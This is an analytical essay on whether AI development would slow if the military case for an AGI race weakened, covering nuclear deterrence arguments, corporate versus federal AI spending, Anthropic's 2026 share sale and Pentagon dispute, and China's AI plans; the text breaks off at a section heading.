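# Would AI development slow if the military case for racing weakened? Investors, company competition and national prestige

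## What is the strategic case for racing, and what would weaken it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of building its successors. Much of that work aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (quoted in Goldstein and Salib, 2025, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) has a stricter definition, under which AGI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond that level, and the boldest claims about military dominance are about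 superintelligence.

American officials often speak of AGI as the prize in a race with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire it. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues cite both as signs that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. The narrative rests on the strategic case, the argument that a state must develop frontier AI fast because a rival that developed it first would gain a decisive military advantage.

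### From AGI to dominance

The strategic case for racing is a chain of claims that begins with AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation helps to build the next, so a lead may widen. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a small head start could grow in this way into a "decisive strategic advantage", a position in which competitors are hopelessly outmatched.

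The leading state then turns the same automated labour to weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest account of this step in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. A US-led coalition, whose equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if progress becomes explosive.

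Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy extends to China or the United States only if AI would also cancel a nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries while their nuclear forces stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well. Sensors might reveal the position of submarines, AI might find every mobile missile launcher, and a missile shield might stop whatever the enemy still managed to fire. A state in that position could dictate terms to everyone else, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare its superiority to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. They do not recommend racing for a monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage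 anyone who tries, but their account shows why a government might fear coming second.

### What a second strike does

A state has a secure second strike when its nuclear force can still retaliate after an enemy strikes first. Submarines, mobile launchers and airborne bombers serve this purpose. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, treats this capacity as the foundation of deterrence. Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Rodriguez that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides keep it. This creates mutual vulnerability, in which each state can destroy the other's cities no matter who strikes first.

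*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. On average a strike yields πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting yields roughly zero, because the peace holds. A strike therefore pays only if V is greater than

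V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, figures chosen only for illustration, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a first strike with a 90% chance of success. The required prize rises to 102 at a 50% chance and 910 at a 10% chance. It grows without limit as π, the chance of success, approaches zero.

In the same paper, nothing similar restrains the AGI race, because the winner dominates the loser in every domain and the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting does not lower the risk of catastrophe either, because the rival runs that risk anyway. But the winner's total dominance is a premise of the paper. If the loser can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after the winner builds AGI, it can still threaten the winner's cities, and the old formula still applies.

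### Why AGI might leave deterrence standing

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive artificial general intelligence, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He says nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, yet its warheads make it quite secure against invasion, despite enormous American advantages in wealth, tanks and warheads. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction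 in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

To undo this, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker must find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons, all more or less at once. This takes thousands of uncertain steps, each relying on hardware working as designed, and the attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. An air traffic system is also hugely complex, but its operators can test and correct it, whereas a first strike happens only once. In terms of the formula, the inability to know π is a bigger problem than a low π, and Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate it.

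The defender can make the attacker's task harder with cheap decoys. Commanders can choose their moves by coin toss, which no intelligence can predict without information it lacks. They can also cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks and put codes on paper. If the oceans did become transparent, the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

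Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear bombs carried to a port by an uncrewed submarine or smuggled in a shipment. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI could detect all smuggling too. He thinks only something like mind control would defeat a determined nuclear state, and that a world with that capability might have worse problems than nuclear weapons.

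He judges that sudden wonder weapons and an AGI-driven shift in the global balance are not likely enough to warrant intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack. He worries more about terrorists with biological weapons and about propaganda that undermines social trust, and he accepts that states may race to restore their deterrents if AGI begins to erode them. He does not claim that companies would build more slowly if governments agreed with him.

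### Deterrence on a deadline

Several critics accept much of this but reply that a deterrent only gives a state more time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that no one is likely to be confident enough to launch a disarming strike. But a nuclear state must use the extra time to strengthen its forces, which requires AI of its own. China, with about 600 warheads and a domestic AI industry, could probably do this. Russia has far more warheads but almost no capacity to compete in AI, so it might keep its missiles and still become irrelevant. A state leading in AI could also make a series of demands on its rivals, each too small to justify nuclear war.

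Rebuilding a deterrent is slow. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A defender on that schedule could be exposed for years. But the attacker also needs time to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Trump administration's estimate of three years for its Golden Dome missile shield, and describes that estimate as generous. Three years would give a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the project.

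*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a sharper challenge, based on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender is at a disadvantage because it must spend ten dollars to counter every dollar of offence. Now suppose AI does most of the design, testing and paperwork that make aerospace hardware expensive, and the leader's interceptor comes to cost $100,000 while the laggard's missile still costs $1 million. The leader can then outbuild whatever the laggard adds. Pimpale thinks AI could cut military hardware costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, making it affordable to deploy radar satellites that track submarines and launchers, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

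This is a good answer to Fearon's confidence in countermeasures. It answers his point about testing much less well, because even a cheap constellation of satellites is part of a system that nobody has tested against a real enemy. The prices are also illustrative, and the scenario requires a wide gap between the two states. Michael Mazarr does not expect such a gap to open suddenly. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects progress to come in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and discoveries to take years to turn into usable weapons.

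Fearon's argument seems more convincing for the United States and China, as long as neither falls far behind. But that condition gives both countries a reason to keep up. Although Mazarr thinks disarming superweapons are unlikely, he wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not give up a significant lead. Confidence in deterrence reduces the value of being first much more than it reduces the danger of falling far behind.

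### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI could actually do. A government that expects a rival to disarm it may act on that belief even if disarming it is impossible. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise warn that the mere impression that an adversary can locate one's nuclear forces might undermine deterrence. Mueller adds that governments have rather little influence on these beliefs compared with companies, which have strong incentives to oversell AGI to attract investment.

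Even if Fearon's argument is correct, it can affect the pace of AI development only if policymakers believe it and believe that their counterparts abroad do too.

Some people will be hard to persuade with any argument about probabilities. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading frontier AI company Anthropic, responds to the nuclear objection. He writes that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or take over a country through surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He grants that these things may all be infeasible and that the deterrent may hold, "but it seems too high stakes to take a risk." For someone who reasons this way, even a small chance that Fearon is mistaken is reason enough not to rely on the deterrent, and no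 one can bring that chance to zero.

### What remains if the strategic case weakens

Besides the fear of being wrong, conventional military power remains a large reason to race. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are vital. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and it probably would not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They conclude that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AGI race could still defend its own territory but would lose the power to police the globe. Fearon partly agrees. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided cyber advantage, which blinded the enemy's command systems while protecting one's own, could greatly strengthen conventional operations for a while. He regards such gains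 as ordinary in the history of military technology, but a defence ministry may still find them enough to justify a budget.

Wealth is another reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI chips as a future currency of economic power, because a data centre full of capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce. Fearon replies to economic arguments that wealth does not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed neighbour. That is true, but governments want growth for many reasons besides conquest.

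If Fearon is right, countries need not fear total subjection to whoever finishes first, which is the most extreme reason to hurry. Much of the security argument would remain. Whether China is seeking this kind of military advantage is a separate question.

### Two tests, and how to measure the pace

The harder difficulty is that military fear is only one of the things driving frontier AI. Investors want returns, companies want to beat each other, and governments want prestige with other states and their own public. AI development may therefore be overdetermined, meaning that more than one of these causes would be enough to produce it alone. For example, a shop might close on Sundays both because the law forbids trading and because the owner goes to church. The owner may be sincere in citing the law, but the shop would stay closed if the law were repealed.

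If investors and competing companies would pay for the same data centres even without military rivalry, a weaker strategic case would do little to slow AI development.

Causes that seem separate can depend on the same thing, so it also matters whether the pace of AI development relies on government help or permission that the security argument justifies. A company may have every commercial reason to build and still need electricity, permits, export rules that hold back its foreign rivals, or a legislature willing to leave it alone. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration promises to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win the race. If voters and officials stopped believing in the race, such help would need another justification. Frontier AI development could therefore have sufficient private motives and still slow down because the state withdrew something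 that those motives could not replace.

Both tests concern the size of any effect as well as whether there is one. Commercial rivalry might keep frontier AI development going at only half the speed, which would be a very large slowdown. Evidence of the pace of frontier development comes from growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), capital spending on data centres and chips, the time between releases, and gains in measured capability, such as scores on standard tests.

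Each of these measures can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in March 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade, but spending and compute leave out better algorithms, which Aschenbrenner credits with at least half of AI progress. Capital spending also lags, since a data centre that opens this year reflects a decision its owner made some time ago. A company can postpone a release while training continues in private. Test scores stop rising once a test becomes too easy, even if the models keep improving. And because pace is a rate, AI development can slow without stopping. If annual spending stopped doubling and held steady, it would remain at its peak, but the pace on that measure would have dropped sharply.

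## How much of frontier AI do companies, rather than states, pay for and direct?

In the United States, companies pay for nearly all frontier AI development and make most of the decisions about it. The federal government funds little of the work and buys little of the output, though its orders led one company to withdraw its best models in 2026.

It is unusual for companies, rather than states, to pay for and direct a technology with obvious military uses. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, compares AI with nuclear energy. European academics supplied the first ideas, the American government built the bomb, and Congress let private firms into civilian nuclear power only in 1954. Companies have led AI from a much earlier stage, while researchers are still finding out what the systems can do. *Attracting Commercial Artificial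 Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis on Pentagon purchasing, describes a military that lags far behind the commercial sector and has to make itself an attractive customer.

### Capital spending against federal budgets

The largest private sums are the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. In January 2026 the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By October they expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. They had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Microsoft had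 cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Federal spending is harder to add up because agencies define AI differently. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Civilian agencies spend a few billion dollars a year on AI research. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced about $320 million for its Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science at the national laboratories. Together these come to roughly $17 billion, though the sum mixes budget years and combines requests with actual spending. Later Pentagon requests may be several times larger.

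Both sides of the comparison are uncertain, so the table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. It uses $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' forecasts. Some rows count only half of that, to allow for warehouses and for cloud services unrelated to frontier AI. The half share and the two higher federal totals are assumptions.

| Company spending counted | Federal spending counted | Ratio | Companies' share |
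|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, $730 billion | Programmes above, $17 billion | 43 to 1 | 98% |
| Half, $365 billion | Programmes above, $17 billion | 21 to 1 | 96% |
| Half, $365 billion | $50 billion | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| Half, $365 billion | $100 billion | under 4 to 1 | 78% |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it assumes the US government would spend about six times the $17 billion total, and it counts every military drone as a contribution to frontier AI. The $17 billion is itself a generous estimate because it also counts drones this way.

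The private side also leaves out companies beyond the big four. SpaceX, the rocket company that also runs the Colossus AI data centres in Tennessee, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Some of the 2026 money is presumably for rockets rather than AI.

Adding up every large number in the news would be the wrong way to correct for this, because many of them are the same money at different stages. Anthropic rents most of its computing power. It has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and SpaceX's AI arm up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. When Amazon builds a data centre, the cost enters its capital spending. Anthropic's payments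 to use the building enter Anthropic's expenses and help Amazon recover that cost, so adding the two figures would count the data centre twice.

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, it arranged a private sale of $26 billion in shares to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of these partners sell chips or computing to AI companies, so part of what they invest may return to them as revenue.

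Long contracts can also make companies' yearly spending look larger than it is. Anthropic's November filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, but only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027. Much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045. Only the yearly figure is comparable to a yearly federal budget, and even that overlaps with spending by the companies that own the data centres.

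### Who owns the computers

Ownership of computing capacity can be used to check the budget figures without relying on how an agency labels its programmes. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) used public information on 500 AI supercomputers that operated between 2019 and 2025 and estimated the performance of each from the number and type of its chips. Companies held about 40% of the total performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share held by governments and universities shrank because companies built much faster.

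The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the 80% figure could be far off. It probably understates the companies' share, because governments and universities tend to announce their supercomputers, while companies often keep theirs quiet. The figure is also worldwide and covers machines accumulated by early 2025. Since then the big American companies have bought far more. Their capital spending was $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion in the same quarter of 2025, and most of it went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua. Unless governments bought at a similar rate, the companies' share has risen.

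The owner of a supercomputer doesn't necessarily decide what runs on it. Anthropic trains frontier models on machines that belong to Amazon and SpaceX, and governments can rent capacity too. But an owner with other customers waiting has some power over all of them, and in the United States the owners who could refuse a frontier developer its computers are mostly other companies. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that it competes for computing power with much richer companies that build rival models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* recounts.

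### The government as a customer

A government that pays for little of the construction could still matter as a buyer. The Pentagon's best-known contracts with frontier developers are those it made in the summer of 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each is worth up to $200 million, though the companies might receive much less.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That is about $49 million a day, so the full value of its Pentagon contract would have covered four days of this spending.

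Anthropic's filings also put a rough upper limit on the federal government's share of its revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company told investors no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the nine months to September 2026, and that the five largest together made up about 25%. American accounting rules treat the federal government as one customer when companies disclose their major customers. If Anthropic followed that convention, federal agencies bought at most about $3.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue over those months. That figure might not include purchases agencies made through a contractor or a cloud marketplace.

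The real share was probably far below the limit. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, the company's executives said in court that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even $1 billion would be only 3% of the revenue Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year, and a smaller share of the full year's revenue.

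The executives feared larger losses outside the Pentagon. They said Anthropic might lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the department, and argued that the label would damage the company's reputation with everyone else. Anthropic was a party to a lawsuit and had a reason to make the harm look serious. Still, its claims suggest that the government's influence extends beyond its own purchases, because a contractor may consider the Pentagon's views when choosing an AI supplier.

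Anthropic is only one company, and its dispute with the US government makes it unusual. SpaceX sells launches to NASA and the Pentagon, so the government's share of its total revenue would be a poor guide to its AI business. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so advertising revenue funds a good deal of frontier AI.

### Who decides what to train and release

A company usually decides whether to start a training run, because it owns or rents the computers and employs the researchers. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A company also decides who gets access to its models. In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model on the same day, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 only for organisations that had passed its checks for cybersecurity or biomedical work.

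Ordinary shareholders do not control such decisions at Anthropic either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, and the government has no formal role in this arrangement. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

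But the government can intervene from outside. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone in response. Fortune (2026) treated this as a warning to potential buyers of the company's shares, since the government had shown it was willing to shut down a flagship product overnight.

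The government has found it much harder to compel Anthropic. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

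Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that Pentagon officials also suggested using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. Using it this way would have been a large step towards state direction of how Anthropic's existing models are used, though not of how fast the company builds new ones.

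OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). When several companies have comparable models, a government can buy from whichever accepts its terms, so it does not need to command any one of them. Buying gives it influence over how the military uses AI, but rather little over when any company trains its next model.

The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* goes further and argues that Washington cannot control its leading technology companies for national security purposes, as Beijing routinely does with its own. It seems right that Washington cannot give these companies orders in the same way, but the claim seems too strong about control in general, given what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

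Companies make some important decisions without the government noticing. Gertz and Kilcrease list four markets for AI companies: businesses, consumers, governments and the company's own internal use. They worry most about visibility into internal use. A company can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it, and Anthropic told investors that its models already write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. A rule that applies only at release would miss this internal use, which may speed up development more than any other use.

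### What companies tell investors and governments

Anthropic's prospectus estimates the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025, which implies a market opportunity of about $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. SpaceX had claimed a market of $28.5 trillion in its share sale. These numbers are closer to ambitions than forecasts. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, which is less than 0.2% of $40 trillion.

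In the same prospectus, Anthropic gives a commercial reason to hurry, saying its success depends largely on continuing to build the most capable models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the core of the business plan to be "closing the loop", which means getting AI to do the research that produces better AI. On his reading, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

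Anthropic's argument has the same structure as the strategic case for racing. Both hold that automated research makes a lead grow, so no one can risk coming second. But in Anthropic's argument the rivals are companies such as OpenAI and Google, and the loser forfeits customers rather than national independence. Someone who agreed with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI could also accept Anthropic's argument.

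Companies talk more about China when they want something from the government. In March 2025 OpenAI argued, in its proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. A favourable copyright rule would also have saved OpenAI a lot of money and legal trouble. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, citing its looser regulation and energy subsidies. A week earlier, according to the Atlantic Council essay, Trump had announced that he would keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

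The timing is a reason to discount these statements somewhat, but it does not make them false. A chief executive can sincerely fear China and also notice that the fear is useful. Statements to investors are probably a better guide to why a company spends, because a company that misleads investors can be sued. But those statements are also meant to sell shares, which gives the company an incentive to claim a market as large as $40 trillion.

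Anthropic also makes some of the security argument to investors. In a letter at the start of the prospectus, the founders warn that authoritarian governments may use AI to build surveillance states, and they commit the company to working with free societies as a counterweight. They mention its existing work for the federal government, many state governments and American allies, including on cybersecurity and intelligence. But Anthropic also told investors that its refusal to drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had cost it revenue, so its conduct in 2026 doesn't fit a pure profit motive or simple obedience to the national security establishment.

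AI companies can be commercially motivated and still want military work. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms of many sizes and found that they generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite its slow and rigid contracting. His research ended before the recent boom and was not limited to frontier developers, but it suggests that many firms want government business without needing it.

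### What the ledger leaves out

The most obvious gap is classified spending. The US intelligence budget, civilian and military, was a little over $100 billion in fiscal 2024, and it also pays for satellites, staff and much else. If a tenth of it went to frontier AI, that would add about $10 billion to the government total, an amount the four big companies spend in five days. A secret project on the scale of Amazon's would need nearly twice the whole intelligence budget, along with chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide.

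Tax relief is larger, though its size depends on how one measures it. Since 2025, federal law has let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they buy it. The ordinary schedule for computers allows 20% in the first year and the rest over the following five. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and pays tax at 21% can therefore deduct an extra $80 billion in the first year, which lowers that year's tax bill by $16.8 billion. It pays this back in later years, when it has no deductions left on those chips. Its lasting gain is the benefit of paying late, worth about $1.7 billion at an interest rate of 5%.

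If all $730 billion of the four companies' spending qualified, Washington would collect about $120 billion less in the first year and would permanently lose about $12 billion. The true cost must be lower, because most buildings and foreign sites do not qualify, but a subsidy of that size would rival the Pentagon's whole request for autonomy and AI, and it does not appear in any AI budget. Many American states add to it by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax. Governments also help with public land, power lines and permits, which may be worth more to a company than their price, because a data centre cannot operate without electricity.

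Some of the private money belongs to foreign states. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, and the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore have bought stakes in frontier developers. These funds may mainly want a good return, but the governments behind them may also hope for influence, technology or standing. China needs separate treatment because the line between company and state is much harder to draw there.

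### Why a share of spending is not a share of causation

Allowing for these gaps, companies probably pay for 88% to 98% of frontier AI spending in the United States. The upper half of that range seems more likely, because much of the federal money counted goes to drones and other things that do little for frontier models. Counting the lasting value of tax relief as public money would lower the top figure by only a percentage point or two.

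The public share of the money, 2% to 12%, does not show how much of the race the state causes. Suppose a company will build a $100 billion data centre only if it expects to earn at least 10% a year. It expects $11 billion a year, but $2 billion of that depends on cheap public land and a quick connection to the grid. Without that help the return would fall to 9% and the company would cancel the project, so the government would have caused the entire investment while supplying a small fraction of its value. If the government instead paid $2 billion towards a data centre that the company would have built anyway, the public share would be 2%, but the government would have caused none of the investment.

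American government spending also helped develop the technical foundations of deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. That work may have been essential, but companies already have the results and would keep them if the government cut research budgets now.

Anthropic's dispute with Washington is a rough test of whether a frontier developer needs the government as a customer. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of that year, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Agencies may not have complied fully, since the founders still listed the federal government among their customers in October. But losing a good part of this business did not stop the company's growth. It probably would not stop OpenAI's or Google's either, although the government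 has never withdrawn from all the developers at once.

However, frontier developers still need the government's permission to sell their models, and they can replace government funding much more easily than that permission. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it judged that it could not offer them within the Commerce Department's rules, and commercial demand could not keep them on sale.

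## Is China racing for military advantage?

China's government openly wants AI for its armed forces, but an army can buy thousands of AI-guided drones without expecting AGI. The strategic case for racing requires a rival that is trying to build AGI first to gain a decisive military advantage. The public evidence that China is doing this is much weaker.

### What the national plans contain

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is critical of the race narrative, traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017. In July of that year the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, translated into English by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) in *Full Translation*. The State Council wanted China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more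 than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion.

Much of the plan deals with economic growth, an ageing population and public services. One of its basic principles leaves the choice of technology largely to companies. But the State Council also describes AI as a new focus of international competition and wants a first-mover advantage. One of the plan's six main tasks is military-civilian integration, under which civilian researchers would help the armed forces with command decisions, war-gaming and equipment.

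The State Council's (2025) AI+ Initiative, issued in August 2025, is mainly about adoption and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its target is for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. AI-powered phones and connected cars count as smart devices, so people could meet part of that target by replacing their phones. The State Council gives national security one clause, asking officials to get better at using AI for it. It also promises "patient capital" for AI and support for very large computing clusters, which frontier developers need.

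The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, runs to 2030. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. General AI appears in part of one sentence. In the English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners encourage work on AI agents, robots and swarms "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". In the same chapter, they promise feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters, which American companies have been building for years.

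That clause may concern AGI, depending on the translation. The Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many jobs instead of one. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead finds the intention in the 2017 plan.

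The phrase alone cannot settle the matter, because Chinese officials use it for very different things. It appears in the names of both a Beijing institute that tries to build agents with human-like cognition and a contest for business applications in Anhui province. On either translation, the clause in the Five-Year Plan has no deadline or budget, while the State Council set a target percentage and year for the adoption of devices.

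### How much money and computing China has

The Five-Year Plan puts China's total research and development spending at 2.8% of a GDP of just over 140 trillion yuan. That is about 3.9 trillion yuan, or roughly $560 billion, from public and private sources across all fields. The four big American technology companies' capital spending for 2026 is larger, at about $730 billion. This is only a rough comparison of scale, because research budgets also pay for salaries.

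Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It later said it would spend more. The original promise averages about $18 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what Microsoft planned to spend in 2026.

The gap is at least as wide among the specialist developers. Zhipu, one of the best known in China, has raised around $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and share listing, according to Transformer. At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing in the first half of 2026, that would have lasted about six weeks.

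State funds do not close the spending gap. In January 2025 Beijing set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). The four American companies now spend that much in four days. A national chip fund set up in 2024 is larger, at 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but it will pay out over many years. Local governments also provide office space, some computing power and their own investments, but nobody has a reliable total for these.

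China also has less computing capacity. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of total performance in early 2025 and China had about 15%, though Chinese owners may disclose less. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese practitioners told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that AI chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, were about two generations behind the best foreign ones (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Chinese frontier developers therefore still train largely on recent Nvidia hardware, which they use through partners outside China.

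These figures are better evidence of limited means than of limited ambition. Chinese developers have done a great deal with little money. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts their best models only two to three months behind the American frontier, though that is at the optimistic end of estimates. But the Chinese government has also turned down some of the computing power it could have had. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing required its companies to seek approval to buy it, and Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold. Beijing probably wants to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought that everything depended on it, would more likely have bought every chip available.

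### What drives the companies

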